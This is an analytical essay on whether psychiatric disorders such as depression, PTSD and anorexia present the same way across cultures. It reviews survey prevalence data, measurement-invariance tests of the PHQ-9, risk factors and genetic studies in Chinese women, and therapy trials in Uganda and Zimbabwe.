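ICD-11: 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

The shorter list leaves out many symptoms that PTSD shares with depression, such as poor sleep, loss of interest and guilt. Patients diagnosed with it should therefore be more alike across countries. But because that similarity comes from dropping symptoms, it is not evidence that the remaining ones are the right core. The same problem arose with schizophrenia, where the WHO's template made patients look alike.

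ICD-11 still requires avoidance for a PTSD diagnosis, though this symptom varies across cultures. A woman whose attacker lives next door may have no way to avoid him, and a sense of threat may be accurate in a country still at war. ICD-11's short list of symptoms also leaves out bodily complaints. The short list is probably easier to translate and apply, but a clinician who asks about nothing else could miss what troubles a survivor most.

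### Anorexia without a fear of fatness

People with anorexia nervosa eat so little that they become dangerously thin. For years the DSM also required an intense fear of becoming fat for the diagnosis. In 1993 the Hong Kong psychiatrist Sing Lee and colleagues reported on 70 Chinese patients with anorexia, of whom 41 (59%) had shown no fear of fatness at any point in their illness. These patients said they ate little because they felt bloated, had no appetite or were not hungry.

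These patients may have hidden a fear of fatness, and some could have had a stomach problem that doctors missed. They also tended to be slim before they fell ill, so they had less reason to worry about being fat. But anorexia without this fear also occurs outside Hong Kong. Doctors in London and Paris who described the illness in the 1870s did not mention a fear of fatness. The fear may therefore be a common modern motive for self-starvation rather than an essential part of the illness.

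Lee's team later reviewed every patient with an eating disorder seen at one specialist clinic in Hong Kong between 1987 and 2007. Fear of fatness became more common among patients with anorexia between the first decade and the second, although 39 of the 115 (34%) did not have it. Bulimia, in which people binge and then purge or fast, also became more common. The journalist Ethan Watters has blamed the press for these changes, because it explained anorexia in Western terms after a schoolgirl died of it on a Hong Kong street in 1994.

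Publicity may have changed what patients felt, or only how they described it. It may also have changed who came to the clinic, since a girl who diets is easier to recognize as anorexic once newspapers have described a similar case. Dieting also became more common in Hong Kong during the same years. Data from one clinic's patients cannot separate these explanations, but they show that a supposedly defining symptom can go from a minority of patients to a majority within about twenty years.

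DSM-5, published in 2013, no longer requires a fear of fatness if the patient persistently behaves in ways that prevent weight gain. The patient must still have a disturbed view of their weight or shape, or fail to recognize how serious their low weight is. A Hong Kong patient who said she ate little because of bloating, and who saw no danger in being so thin, would qualify today. If she understood the danger and had no concern about her shape, a clinician might diagnose avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder, which DSM-5 introduced for people who eat too little for other reasons.

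### Which disorders vary most?

The most likely order, from least to most variable in presentation, is schizophrenia, PTSD, depression, the anxiety disorders and anorexia. Schizophrenia's place is the best supported because researchers used the same interview in many countries and found the same core symptoms, although their selection of patients contributed to the similarity. Anorexia is last because most of Lee's early patients lacked a symptom that then defined the disorder. However, that evidence comes mainly from one city, and the refusal to eat hardly varied.

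The order of the middle three is little better than a guess, because no study has compared all five disorders in the same populations with the same methods, and "anxiety disorders" covers conditions that may vary by very different amounts. The ranking would also change if it covered more than symptoms. Jablensky thinks that schizophrenia varies most across cultures in its course and outcome, so it might not come first in a ranking based on those.

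## Surveys, and tests of whether a scale means the same everywhere

Many people with depression never see a doctor, so the number of patients in clinics is a poor measure of how common it is. Survey teams find the others by visiting randomly chosen homes and asking everyone the same questions. If the questions work equally well everywhere, the answers should show where depression is more common.

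### Very different rates from similar interviews

*Cross-national epidemiology of major depression and bipolar disorder* (Weissman, Bland and colleagues, 1996) combined surveys of about 38,000 people in ten countries. In Taiwan, 1.5% of people had ever had major depression, compared with 19.0% in Beirut. Rates of bipolar disorder varied less, though still fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. The pattern of depression was much more uniform than its rate. In every country more women than men had been depressed, and most depressed people at every site reported insomnia and loss of energy.

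The teams behind those surveys had not agreed on how to translate the questions or train the interviewers. The WHO later coordinated the World Mental Health surveys, which had common rules for both. *Cross-national epidemiology of DSM-IV major depressive episode* (Bromet, Andrade and colleagues, 2011) analysed the answers of 89,037 adults in 18 countries. The share who had ever had a major depressive episode still ranged from 6.5% in Shenzhen, China, to 21.0% in France. The share who had had one in the past year ranged from 2.2% in Japan to 10.4% in São Paulo.

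A survey in Nigeria found a lifetime rate of only 3.1%, but Bromet and colleagues left it out because they doubted people there were willing to tell strangers about their symptoms. That doubt is reasonable, but including Nigeria would make the highest rate nearly seven times the lowest, instead of about three times, so the published range understates how much the surveys disagreed.

The newest pooled analysis of these surveys, *Age of onset and cumulative risk of mental disorders* (2023), covers 156,331 people in 29 countries. Major depression was one of the two most common disorders among both men and women. The researchers did not assess ethnicity, so they could not compare ethnic groups within a country.

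Measured rates of depression can differ widely even between neighbouring countries. Kalungi, Ssembajjwe and colleagues (2026), in *Risk factors for major depressive disorder among adults recruited from hospital settings*, gave the same standard interview to 7,073 adults in four African countries. The lifetime rate of depression was 8.4% in South Africa, 7.9% in Uganda, 1.2% in Ethiopia and 0.3% in Kenya, where two of 682 people met the criteria. They suggest that poverty, stigma and family support might explain the differences. But they also cite a rate of 4.4% for Kenya's general population, so the 0.3% seems more likely to reflect a problem with recruitment or interviewing than an almost complete absence of depression.

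### Real difference, reluctance or a higher threshold

Depression may really be rarer in Shenzhen than in France, perhaps because people in Shenzhen have less stress or more support. Or they may know they have been depressed but prefer not to tell an interviewer. They may also have a higher threshold for reporting symptoms, so that tiredness or sadness has to be worse before they answer "yes".

If some countries have low rates of depression because the threshold for diagnosis is higher there, the people who do qualify should be unusually ill. In 2002 Gregory Simon and colleagues checked this using the WHO study of primary care in 14 countries. Bromet and colleagues report that the team found depressed patients were generally most impaired where depression was rarest. Symptoms also clustered in much the same way in every country. Simon's team concluded that the concept of a depressive episode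 was valid in all 14 countries, but that the DSM criteria might identify different levels of severity in different countries.

A comparison of Korea and the United States points to the same conclusion. *Cross-national difference in the prevalence of depression caused by the diagnostic threshold* (Chang, Hahm and colleagues, 2008) compared surveys of 5,349 Koreans and 7,423 Americans. Among people who met the criteria for depression, Koreans reported more trouble at work than Americans. They were also more likely to report low energy and poor concentration, but less likely to report depressed mood and thoughts of death. Chang and colleagues attribute Korea's lower rate of depression to a higher diagnostic threshold.

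Lee (2025) explains the same finding by a tendency to give socially desirable answers, which is closer to reluctance. The two explanations are hard to separate in a survey, because a woman who doesn't regard her low mood as a symptom and a woman who hides it both answer no.

Bromet and colleagues also expected to find a higher threshold in some countries, but their results were evidence against it. Their interviewers began with three questions, about sadness, discouragement and loss of interest lasting several days or longer. They asked about other symptoms only if the person said yes to at least one. These opening questions are easy to say yes to, so if thresholds were the problem, the answers should have varied less between countries than the diagnoses did, but they didn't.

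| Survey | Said yes to an opening question | Of those, had ever met the criteria | Lifetime rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, China | 54.6% | 12.0% | 6.5% |
| Japan | 29.9% | 22.2% | 6.6% |
| Pondicherry, India | 25.0% | 35.9% | 9.0% |
| Ukraine | 82.4% | 17.7% | 14.6% |
| United States | 62.0% | 30.9% | 19.2% |
| France | 65.0% | 32.3% | 21.0% |

Across all 18 countries, the highest share of people who said yes to an opening question was 3.3 times the lowest. Among those people, the highest share who had ever met the criteria for depression was 3.0 times the lowest, so the opening answers varied about as much as the later step. Depressed people were also more impaired in countries with higher rates of depression (a correlation of 0.48). Bromet and colleagues take this as indirect support for real differences in how common depression is.

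They suggest that Simon's opposite result came from studying patients. People go to a doctor because they are distressed or because they cannot function, so in a sample of patients, those with more of one problem can seem to have less of the other. This is a fair objection to Simon's study, but it doesn't apply to Chang's, which used samples of the general population.

The argument for real differences has two weaknesses. A correlation of 0.48 across so few countries is only borderline statistically significant. Respondents also rated their own impairment, on a scale from 0 to 100. In Shenzhen, people who were currently depressed averaged 3.3 and people who had never been depressed averaged 0.5, compared with 15.8 and 3.0 in the United States. People who report symptoms only when they feel very bad may also report lost workdays only when they feel very bad. Countries with low rates of depression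 would then have low impairment scores too, even if their depressed people were just as ill.

The explanation may also differ from country to country. Shenzhen and Japan had almost the same lifetime rate, but few people in Japan said yes to the opening questions. In Shenzhen more than half did, and few of them went on to meet the criteria for a diagnosis. A high threshold for the later questions would produce the Shenzhen pattern, but the pattern could also mean that short spells of sadness are common there and serious depression is rare.

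Some of the difference in lifetime depression rates between richer and poorer countries may come from how well people remember past episodes. The average lifetime rate was 14.6% in the richer countries and 11.1% in the poorer ones, but the rates for the past year were almost equal, at 5.5% and 5.9%. Bromet and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that people in poorer countries forget more of their past episodes, though depression might instead last longer there. They suggest that researchers might do better to compare recent depression.

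A different question can reverse the order of countries. In *Health system use and experience among people with poor mental health*, people in 18 countries rated their own mental health on a five-point scale. In China 39.6% called it poor or fair, the highest share in the survey, compared with 4.7% in Nigeria. This counts against the idea that people in China will not admit to any mental trouble. But the result depends heavily on the word "fair", which could easily sound worse in one language than in another.

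### How one question can favour one group

Statisticians can make the idea of a threshold exact. For a question with a yes or no answer, a common model gives the probability that a person says yes:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(severity − b)))

Severity is how depressed the person is. Nobody can observe it directly, so statisticians estimate it from all the answers, usually on a scale where 0 is the average of a reference group and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The threshold *b* is the severity at which half of people say yes. The discrimination *a* is how sharply the share of people saying yes rises with severity around that point. A question with a large *a* separates people just below the threshold from people just above it. Researchers learn almost nothing about depression from a question whose *a* is near zero.

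Suppose a question about hopelessness has an *a* of 1.5 in two countries, but a threshold of 0.5 in the first and 1.0 in the second. For a person with a severity of 1, the chance of answering yes is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.75)), or 68%, in the first country and 1 / (1 + exp(0)), or 50%, in the second. When equally depressed people have different chances of answering yes because of where they live, the question shows differential item functioning, which is a failure of measurement invariance in a single question.

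A gap of that size matters more when a diagnosis depends on many answers. If the same were true of all nine symptoms of depression, and answers depended only on severity, the person in the first country would have an 87% chance of reporting at least five symptoms, while the equally depressed person in the second would have a 50% chance.

The discrimination can also differ. If it fell from 1.5 to 0.5 in the second country while the threshold stayed at 0.5 in both, a person with a severity of 1 would say yes 56% of the time instead of 68%, and a person with a severity of 0 would say yes 44% of the time instead of 32%. The question would understate depression among people who are more ill and overstate it among people who are less ill, and no single correction to the scores would fix both errors.

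### Three levels of invariance

Researchers usually test invariance in steps. They begin with a model that lets the questions work differently in each group, then require the discriminations to be equal across groups, and then the thresholds as well. If a step makes the model fit the answers noticeably worse, they conclude that the groups differ in whatever that step set equal. Many measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1, and reject a level of invariance if the index falls by more than about 0.01.

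| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go together | The general structure of the answers, but not scores |
| Metric | Also how strongly each question reflects severity | How severity relates to other things, such as income |
| Scalar | Also the thresholds | Average scores |

Ranking countries by their scores therefore requires scalar invariance. Some scales do not reach even the level below it. *Cross-cultural validity of the Pediatric Symptom Checklist* tested a questionnaire for young people in five countries of the Global South. The questions fell into the same groups everywhere, but the CFI dropped by 0.041 when the researchers required each question to be equally informative in every country.

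When only a few questions work differently across countries, researchers often let those differ and keep the rest equal, which they call partial scalar invariance. *Cross-national validation of the MHQoL*, a study of a seven-question quality-of-life scale, did not find full scalar invariance. The researchers let some thresholds differ between countries for self-image, independence, relationships and physical health, then compared the countries. This is a sensible repair if the remaining questions work the same way, but altering four of the seven leaves only three unaltered to support the comparison.

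Invariance tests also cannot detect an equal reluctance to mention every symptom, though they can detect a particular reluctance to mention one, such as guilt. The model depends only on the difference between severity and threshold, so a person with a severity of 1 and a threshold of 1 has the same 50% chance of saying yes as a person with a severity of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5. If people in one country had a higher threshold for every question by the same amount, the model would fit perfectly but underestimate how depressed they were. This kind of general reluctance is one of the main rival explanations for the low rates in East Asia.

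### Depressed women in China and the West

Kendler, Aggen and colleagues (2015) ran the most careful test of the DSM criteria themselves, in *The similarity of the structure of DSM-IV criteria for major depression*. They used data from CONVERGE, a Chinese study of genes and other risk factors, which had recruited 6,008 women with at least two episodes of depression from 57 mental health centres and hospital departments. All were aged 30 to 60 and had four Han Chinese grandparents.

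Kendler and colleagues then picked women from existing Western studies who matched these patients as closely as possible in age, history and treatment. This left 830 women from a mainly British study, 294 from the Netherlands, and 629 and 141 from two American surveys.

Any two studies differ in their interviews, translations and recruitment, so some failure of invariance was likely even if culture played no role. Kendler and colleagues therefore asked whether the Chinese women differed from the Western samples more than the Western samples differed from one another. They compared the samples two at a time, requiring each of the nine criteria to have the same discrimination and threshold in both.

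| Samples compared on the nine criteria | Fit (CFI and a similar index; 0.90 is adequate, 0.95 good) |
|---|---|
| China with each of the four Western samples | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Best pair of Western samples | about 0.94 |
| Two other Western pairs | about 0.90 |
| Remaining three Western pairs | below 0.83 |

On average, the Chinese and Western samples matched each other at least as well as the Western samples matched among themselves. A third index, which measures error, was good for all four comparisons with China. Samples assessed with versions of the same interview did not match better than samples assessed with different ones. The best match was between the British study and an American survey, which used different interviews from each other.

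The team also split the criteria for weight, appetite, sleep and movement into opposites, such as sleeping too little and sleeping too much. They modelled the resulting 14 symptoms with two dimensions instead of one. They left out the British study because it had not recorded these symptoms separately. Fit was about 0.90 between China and each of the three remaining samples, and about 0.91 and 0.87 for the two Western pairs.

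Kendler and colleagues think these results support Birnbaum's distinction between the core of an illness and its cultural colouring. They argue that if the criteria mostly reflected culture, the structure of the answers should have differed much more in China. The earlier comparison of patients in Changsha and Toronto gives some support, since it also found no differential item functioning in its bodily or psychological scales.

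The result is good evidence against the claim that the DSM symptoms form a coherent group only in the West. But the study included only women who already met the criteria, so it would have excluded a Chinese woman with exhaustion and headaches who denied both low mood and loss of interest. Nearly all the women had most of the symptoms, and thresholds are hard to estimate when almost all the answers are yes. The women had also sought treatment for repeated episodes, and Kendler and colleagues warn that milder cases in the community might look different.

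The team measured only how well each model fitted as a whole, so a criterion that worked differently in China could have gone unnoticed among eight that worked the same. The study shows that the DSM's criteria relate to one another in similar ways across the groups compared. It does not show that the list is complete, because it could not test symptoms that the DSM leaves out, such as the social isolation, crying and anger that people in many countries describe.

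The size of the Chinese sample may also have helped, an advantage the Western pairs did not have. It was between 7 and 43 times as large as the Western sample it was paired with, so the joint model would mostly have fitted the Chinese answers. A poor match with a few hundred Western women would therefore have lowered the overall score less than it would between samples of similar size.

Kendler and colleagues had to let the average severity differ between samples, so a general reluctance to report symptoms in China would not have counted against invariance. Their study makes it more likely that depressed Chinese and Western patients have the same disorder, but it does not explain why surveys find fewer depressed people in China.

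### Invariance of the PHQ-9

Researchers have tested the PHQ-9 for invariance on many more people. The test is much the same, except that each question has four possible answers and therefore three thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring answers, such as "not at all" and "several days".

For *Factorial invariance of the Spanish version of the PHQ-9*, Caldichoury, Morales-Asencio and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 12,124 people in 15 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. They report scalar invariance by sex and by country, with almost no change in fit from one step to the next. They also report strict invariance, which also requires the random variation in each answer to be equal across groups.

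The result is less general than one might expect from a study of 15 countries. Everyone answered in Spanish, on an online form that spread through universities, hospitals, professional associations and WhatsApp groups, so the participants probably had more in common than the populations of their countries do. The published statistics also do not fit a comparison of 15 countries. Each group should add 24 degrees of freedom in this model, but the total for the first step is 144, which corresponds to six groups. The paper describes no such grouping, so it is unclear which countries the test compared.

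Answers about sleep, energy and appetite were more strongly correlated than depression alone could explain, so Caldichoury and colleagues also adjusted the model to let those answers correlate for other reasons. Illness, overwork or a new baby can disturb all three without causing depression.

Other studies between countries mostly find that the PHQ-9 works similarly:

| Groups compared | Result for the PHQ-9 |
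|---|---|
| Armenia and Georgia | Scalar invariance |
| Britain, Ireland, Spain and Italy | Small differences in single questions |
| Six ethnic groups in Europe, including Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan and Ghanaian people | Invariance |

The first of these, *Psychometric properties of the Armenian and Georgian versions of the PHQ-9*, also tested an anxiety scale and a well-being scale on the same people. Both failed even metric invariance, so the method could detect a difference between these countries. In the four-country study, *Measurement invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) and Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, Spanish participants scored slightly lower on the question about suicidal thoughts than British participants with the same overall level of depression. The difference was too small to affect total scores much.

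The comparison of ethnic groups is probably the most relevant to culture, because its participants came from families with roots on several continents. *Adaptation to San Martín Quechua and psychometric analysis* cites it along with some much larger studies, including one of 90,846 people in Brazil and one of 30,449 in Peru. But the Brazilian study compared people by age and sex, and the Peruvian study added characteristics such as education and whether they lived in a town. The Quechua study compared Quechua speakers with one another. Such studies, however large, show only that scores are comparable within a population.

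Randriamady and colleagues found that the adapted PHQ-8 was invariant by sex, age, education and ethnicity among 809 participants in Madagascar, so a health worker there can reasonably compare a man's score with a woman's. It is still unclear whether a score of 12 means the same thing in a Malagasy fishing village as it does in Boston.

Invariance can also fail within one country. *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale* tested 5,347 people in a representative Korean sample. Scalar invariance held between people under and over 65, but not between men and women, or between married, formerly married and single people. Men and women with the same overall level of depression answered the sleep question differently. Both failures were slight, with the CFI falling by 0.012 for sex and 0.016 for marital status, but marital status still made more difference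 to the PHQ-9 in Korea than nationality did between Armenia and Georgia.

The PHQ-9 has done well in these tests, so a large distortion in any one question seems unlikely among the groups they covered. Most of the international comparisons were between neighbouring countries or people who shared a language. None of them could rule out a general difference in how readily people report symptoms.

### Does a score of 10 mean depression everywhere?

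Researchers can get around the blind spot by comparing questionnaire scores with diagnoses from interviews. If people in some population under-report every symptom on a form but speak more openly to a clinician, those the clinician finds depressed will have low scores, and the best cut-off for that population will be below 10.

A cut-off of 10 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity against semi-structured interviews in the pooled analysis of 44,503 people that Köse and colleagues cite. But a cut-off that is best on average can be wrong for particular groups. *Validation of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Korean version in the elderly population* (2008) recommends a cut-off of 5 for older Koreans. This fits the idea that Koreans have a higher threshold for reporting symptoms, although it may have as much to do with age as with culture.

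Cut-offs vary widely even within one language. According to *Validity of the Spanish-Language Patient Health Questionnaires 2 and 9*, the best cut-off ranged from 5 to 12 across eight studies that looked for one, and was below 10 in six of them. The cut-offs from those six studies had a combined sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 82%, about as good as a cut-off of 10 in the worldwide analysis. A clinic that used 10 for the same people would have missed some depressed patients whom the lower cut-offs caught.

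Some of the range in cut-offs from 5 to 12 is probably due to chance, and some may come from differences in how ill the patients were or which interview the researchers used. The range therefore doesn't show that every Spanish-speaking population needs its own cut-off. Researchers in such studies typically try every possible cut-off on their own participants and report the one that works best. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) examines this practice. Suppose a study has 100 participants, of whom 10 are depressed. If one of those 10 happens to score 8 instead of 10, the sensitivity of the usual cut-off falls by ten percentage points, and a cut-off of 8 looks better. Another 100 people from the same town might give a best cut-off of 11.

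A local cut-off from a small study may therefore be worse than the standard one. A health service that suspects the standard cut-off of 10 is wrong for its patients needs to interview enough depressed people to distinguish a real difference from chance, then check the new cut-off on a second group of patients. It also needs interviewers whom patients will talk to. If patients hide their sadness from the interviewer as well as on the questionnaire, the study will support a cut-off that misses them.

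## Whether causes and treatment effects are shared

The same symptoms can have different causes. Fatigue, poor sleep and weight loss can come from depression or tuberculosis, and a questionnaire about them could pass every test of invariance even if it couldn't be used to distinguish the two. In 1970 the American psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze therefore proposed checking a diagnosis against evidence other than symptoms, such as whether the condition runs in families and how patients fare later. Researchers have since added risk factors, genes and response to treatment. If people who meet the criteria for depression in China have the same risk factors as those in the Netherlands, and recover with the same treatments, that supports the diagnosis in a way that symptoms alone cannot. Kendler and colleagues argue that, without a biological test, evidence on whether depression is the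 same in China and the West must come from known risk factors and symptoms.

### Risk factors among Chinese women

Researchers on CONVERGE, the Chinese study whose symptom data Kendler and colleagues compared with Western samples, also asked the depressed women what had happened to them before they fell ill. They compared these patients with about 6,000 women who had never been depressed. They report the results as odds ratios, which here are the odds of a past experience among the depressed women divided by the odds among the others, so 1 means no association.

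Chen, Cai and colleagues (2014), in *Childhood Sexual Abuse and the Development of Recurrent Major Depression*, asked about abuse on a paper form because people disclose it more readily in private. The first odds ratio in the table is adjusted for age and education. The second is also adjusted for parental depression, quality of parenting, and physical abuse or neglect.

| Abuse before age 16 | Depressed women | Other women | Odds ratio | After further adjustment |
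|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 10.6% | 2.1% | 4.06 | 2.17 |
| Without genital contact | 3.2% | 1.1% | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| Genital contact | 4.5% | 0.7% | 5.24 | 3.09 |
| Attempted or completed intercourse | 3.0% | 0.3% | 10.65 | 3.07 |

Western studies also find that the risk of depression rises with the severity of abuse, but the size of the increase is harder to compare. *A Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of the Association Between Childhood Maltreatment* lists an American survey of people aged 60 or over with an odds ratio of 3.66 for sexual abuse. This is close to the 4.06 found in China, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.01 to 13.20. In China, the difference in risk between genital contact and intercourse disappeared after the further adjustment, so some of the apparent effect of the worst abuse may come from other problems in the home.

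The women in CONVERGE also reported far less abuse than women in comparable samples outside China, where between 25% and 30% report some form of it. Abuse may have been rarer in China, or women there may have underreported it. If depressed women were more willing to report abuse than women without depression, the odds ratios are too high. But this difference alone could explain the result only if depressed women were about five times as willing, which is hard to believe.

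*Examining the relationship between lifetime stressful life events* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2011) found that 14 of 16 stressful events were more common among the depressed women than among the others in the first part of the CONVERGE sample. The median odds ratio was 1.6. The ratio was 11.15 for rape (reported by only 37 women), 3.98 for serious neglect, 2.26 for divorce or the end of a relationship, and 1.27 for a death in the family. At least one event had happened to 72% of the depressed women and 59% of the others. This gap is smaller than in Western reviews, where depressed people report about twice as many events as other people.

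Depression can also cause some of these events, such as divorce. Tao and colleagues point out that neglect and physical abuse came before the first episode of depression in at least 99% of cases, but this was almost certain because the questions were about childhood and the study admitted only women whose first episode came at 14 or later. A better reason to trust the answers is that the depressed women were no more likely than the other women to report natural disasters or seeing someone injured. If depression had simply made them remember more misfortune, they should have reported more of those events too.

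Neuroticism, a tendency to worry and become upset easily, is one of the best-known risk factors for depression in the West. Xia, He and colleagues (2011), in *The relationship between neuroticism, major depressive disorder and comorbid disorders*, report an odds ratio of 1.37 per standard deviation, slightly below the usual Western figure of about 1.5. The 1.37 is probably mislabelled. An odds ratio of 1.37 per standard deviation would put the average scores of people with and without depression about a third of a standard deviation apart, but the averages were 12.7 and 3.6 on a 23-point scale, a gap of nearly two standard deviations. If 1.37 is the ratio per point, the association was much stronger than in the West. Part of it may result from the illness, since an episode of depression can raise neuroticism scores.

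European community samples average about 10 on the same scale, compared with 3.6 for the Chinese women who had never been depressed. Xia and colleagues suggest that this difference may be linked to China's low rate of depression. The low Chinese scores could also reflect the reluctance to admit distress that makes surveys hard to interpret, although the Chinese patients were evidently not reluctant.

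Kendler and colleagues also note that in CONVERGE, as in Western samples, women whose depression began early were more likely to have relatives with depression.

So Chinese women who meet the DSM criteria have broadly the same risk factors as Western women who do, though the size of each effect is uncertain. CONVERGE did not recruit depressed women who fall outside the criteria, so their risk factors are unknown.

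### Genes and ancestry

Genetic studies depend less on what people remember or will admit about their past, although researchers still have to decide who counts as depressed. In a genome-wide association study, researchers search millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs for versions that are more common among people with depression. Each version changes the risk only slightly, so the studies need very large samples.

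The largest study so far is *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025), by the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, an international group that pools genetic data.

| Ancestry | People with depression | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| European | 525,197 | 3,362,335 |
| Multiple or mixed | 108,578 | 163,587 |
| Hispanic or Latin American | 22,927 | 340,403 |
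| East Asian | 18,709 | 349,619 |
| African | 9,649 | 122,347 |
| South Asian | 3,748 | 25,934 |

Ancestry is an even worse proxy for culture than nationality is. Geneticists mostly assign people to ancestry groups by how similar their DNA is, so a Californian whose great-grandparents came from Guangzhou counts as East Asian.

Researchers compare two groups by estimating a genetic correlation, which is 1 if the same variants affect risk in the same proportions in both groups and 0 if their effects are unrelated. Early estimates for depression in East Asians and Europeans were low. *Genetic effects influencing risk for major depressive disorder in China and Europe*, which used the CONVERGE data, put the correlation at 0.33, or 0.41 for recurrent depression. Giannakopoulou, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *The Genetic Architecture of Depression in Individuals of East Asian Ancestry*, also got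 0.41 for clinically diagnosed depression. They contrasted this with 0.98 for schizophrenia. The difference fits the other evidence that schizophrenia varies less across cultures than depression does.

A newer estimate is much higher. Meng, Navoly and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-ancestry genome-wide association study of major depression aids locus discovery*, found correlations of at least 0.75 between Europeans and each of three other groups: East Asian, African, and Hispanic or Latin American. They had more East Asian cases than the 2021 study and combined several definitions of depression. The 2021 estimate was also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.1 to 0.7. Depression therefore probably has largely the same genetic basis in East Asians and Europeans, but the estimate could easily change again.

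### Why risk scores transfer poorly

A polygenic score adds up a person's risk variants, weighting each by its effect in an earlier study. The 2025 study's best score explained 5.8% of the variation in Europeans' underlying risk of depression. For other groups the researchers had to use a simpler score, which explained 3.9% in Europeans and between about 0.6% and 4.5% in most of the other samples. The simpler score did worst in people of African ancestry. It did not predict depression in the largest African-ancestry sample, which was made up of American veterans. Training the score on people of all ancestries made no clear difference, perhaps because each of the other groups was still small.

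A score can fail in this way even if the disorder and its causes are identical. One reason is that variants differ in frequency. In the data of Giannakopoulou and colleagues, one version of a variant on chromosome 22 makes up 34% of copies in Europeans and 2% in East Asians. The variation in risk that a variant accounts for is proportional to

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × effect²

where *p* is its frequency. Even if each copy had exactly the same effect in both groups, this variant would account for about 11 times as much of the variation among Europeans. A score that relies on such variants will distinguish Europeans from one another much better than it distinguishes East Asians.

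Another reason is that the variants in a score are often only markers. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a harmless variant can indicate a harmful one nearby. In a population with a different history, the two may not be inherited together, and the marker then predicts nothing, even though the harmful variant is just as harmful.

These explanations may not be enough for depression. Meng and colleagues took about 200 stretches of DNA already linked to depression in Europeans and estimated how many should also be linked to it in each other group, given the group's sample size, how common the genetic variants are in it, and how often they are inherited together. They found 27% of the expected number in people of African ancestry, 29% in both East and South Asians, and 63% in the Hispanic or Latin American group, many of whom have European ancestors. In a separate comparison among Europeans,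 they found more than the expected number.

That looks like evidence of a real difference, and it is hard to reconcile with a genetic correlation of 0.75. But how each study recruited people and defined depression must matter a great deal, because transfer can be poor even between Europeans. Giannakopoulou and colleagues made a similar calculation and found only 40% of the expected number in a Finnish sample, compared with 86% in customers of the testing company 23andMe, also of European ancestry.

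Society can also change what a gene does. In people of European ancestry, variants that raise body weight also tend to raise the risk of depression. In East Asians, Giannakopoulou and colleagues found a weak association in the opposite direction. They suggest that such variants may lead to depression only where people look down on those who are overweight. If so, the genetic causes of depression would differ between countries with different attitudes to weight, though the illness itself could still be the same.

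### Causes that are not specific to depression

Shared causes are weaker evidence for a shared disorder when those causes lead to many disorders. Childhood abuse raises the risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, eating disorders and psychosis as well as depression, and neuroticism predicts both anxiety disorders and depression. If the Chinese patients had some other condition that stress and neuroticism also bring on, the CONVERGE results would look much the same.

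The genetic results have this problem too. Giannakopoulou and colleagues compared clinical depression in East Asians with several disorders in Europeans. The genetic correlation was 0.71 with bipolar disorder, 0.45 with schizophrenia and 0.41 with depression. These estimates are too imprecise to rank with confidence, and they don't show that depressed people in China have bipolar disorder.

Stressful events also can't distinguish illness from ordinary unhappiness, since divorce and neglect can cause either. A better test would use causes that are more specific to depression. If something raised the risk of depression much more than the risk of anxiety in both Europe and China, the result would be hard to explain as general distress.

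### Treatment trials in Uganda and Zimbabwe

Kleinman's patients with neurasthenia improved on antidepressants, but he had no untreated group for comparison. Two African trials had comparison groups, and both used local ideas of illness to select and assess patients.

In 2003 Paul Bolton and colleagues reported a trial of group interpersonal therapy in 30 villages in southern Uganda, a region devastated by AIDS. Interpersonal therapy, which Americans had developed for depression, helps people connect their mood with a death, a quarrel, a change in their lives or loneliness. Villagers had earlier described two syndromes that resemble depression, *yo'kwekyawa* (roughly, hating oneself) and *okwekubazida* (pitying oneself). The researchers looked for people who believed they had one of these syndromes and whose neighbours agreed. They interviewed these people with a locally adapted symptom checklist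 and selected the most severe cases among those who met, or nearly met, the DSM criteria for depression.

Of the 248 people who agreed to take part, those in half the villages had group therapy for 90 minutes a week over 16 weeks, led by local people with brief training. Scores on the checklist fell by 17.5 points with therapy and 3.6 without it. The share who met the criteria for major depression fell from 86% to 6.5% in the therapy villages and from 94% to 54.7% in the others. Six months after the therapy ended, the shares were about 12% and 55%.

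The Friendship Bench in Zimbabwe goes further in using local terms. Trained lay health workers, many of them grandmothers, talk with patients on a bench outside a clinic and help them choose one problem and work out what to do about it. For a trial published in 2016, Dixon Chibanda and colleagues randomly assigned 24 clinics in Harare to offer either the Friendship Bench or enhanced usual care. They selected 573 patients who scored at least 9 on the Shona Symptom Questionnaire, a set of 14 questions developed in Zimbabwe that covers *kufungisisa*, or thinking too much.

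After six months, the average score on the local questionnaire was 3.8 in the Friendship Bench group and 8.9 in the comparison group. On the imported questionnaire, the PHQ-9, 13.7% of the Friendship Bench group scored 11 or more, compared with 49.9% of the comparison group. The benefit was therefore much the same on both.

These large effects are good evidence that talking therapies can help people whose distress researchers have identified in local terms. They are weaker evidence of which disorder those people had. The Shona questionnaire was designed to cover depression and anxiety together, and solving a pressing problem should help with either. Interpersonal therapy works for bulimia as well as depression. In Uganda, much of the benefit may have come from weekly company and practical help from neighbours. The trial could not rule this out because the comparison villages had no group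 meetings of another kind.

### Does adapting a therapy help?

Both teams changed the therapy to suit the people receiving it. Such cultural adaptation can mean translating the materials, using familiar sayings, choosing different therapists or changing the advice. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 78 studies with nearly 14,000 participants, Gordon Hall and colleagues found that adapted treatments outperformed unadapted versions of the same treatment by about half a standard deviation.

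Pim Cuijpers and colleagues got a different result in 2018 when they combined 253 trials of therapy for depression, 32 of them from non-Western countries. In those countries, therapy beat the comparison condition by 1.10 standard deviations, or 0.73 after correcting for unpublished negative results. The effect was larger than in Western trials, possibly because "usual care" often meant no care, or because many of the trials were of low quality. Trials of adapted therapy found no larger effects than the rest.

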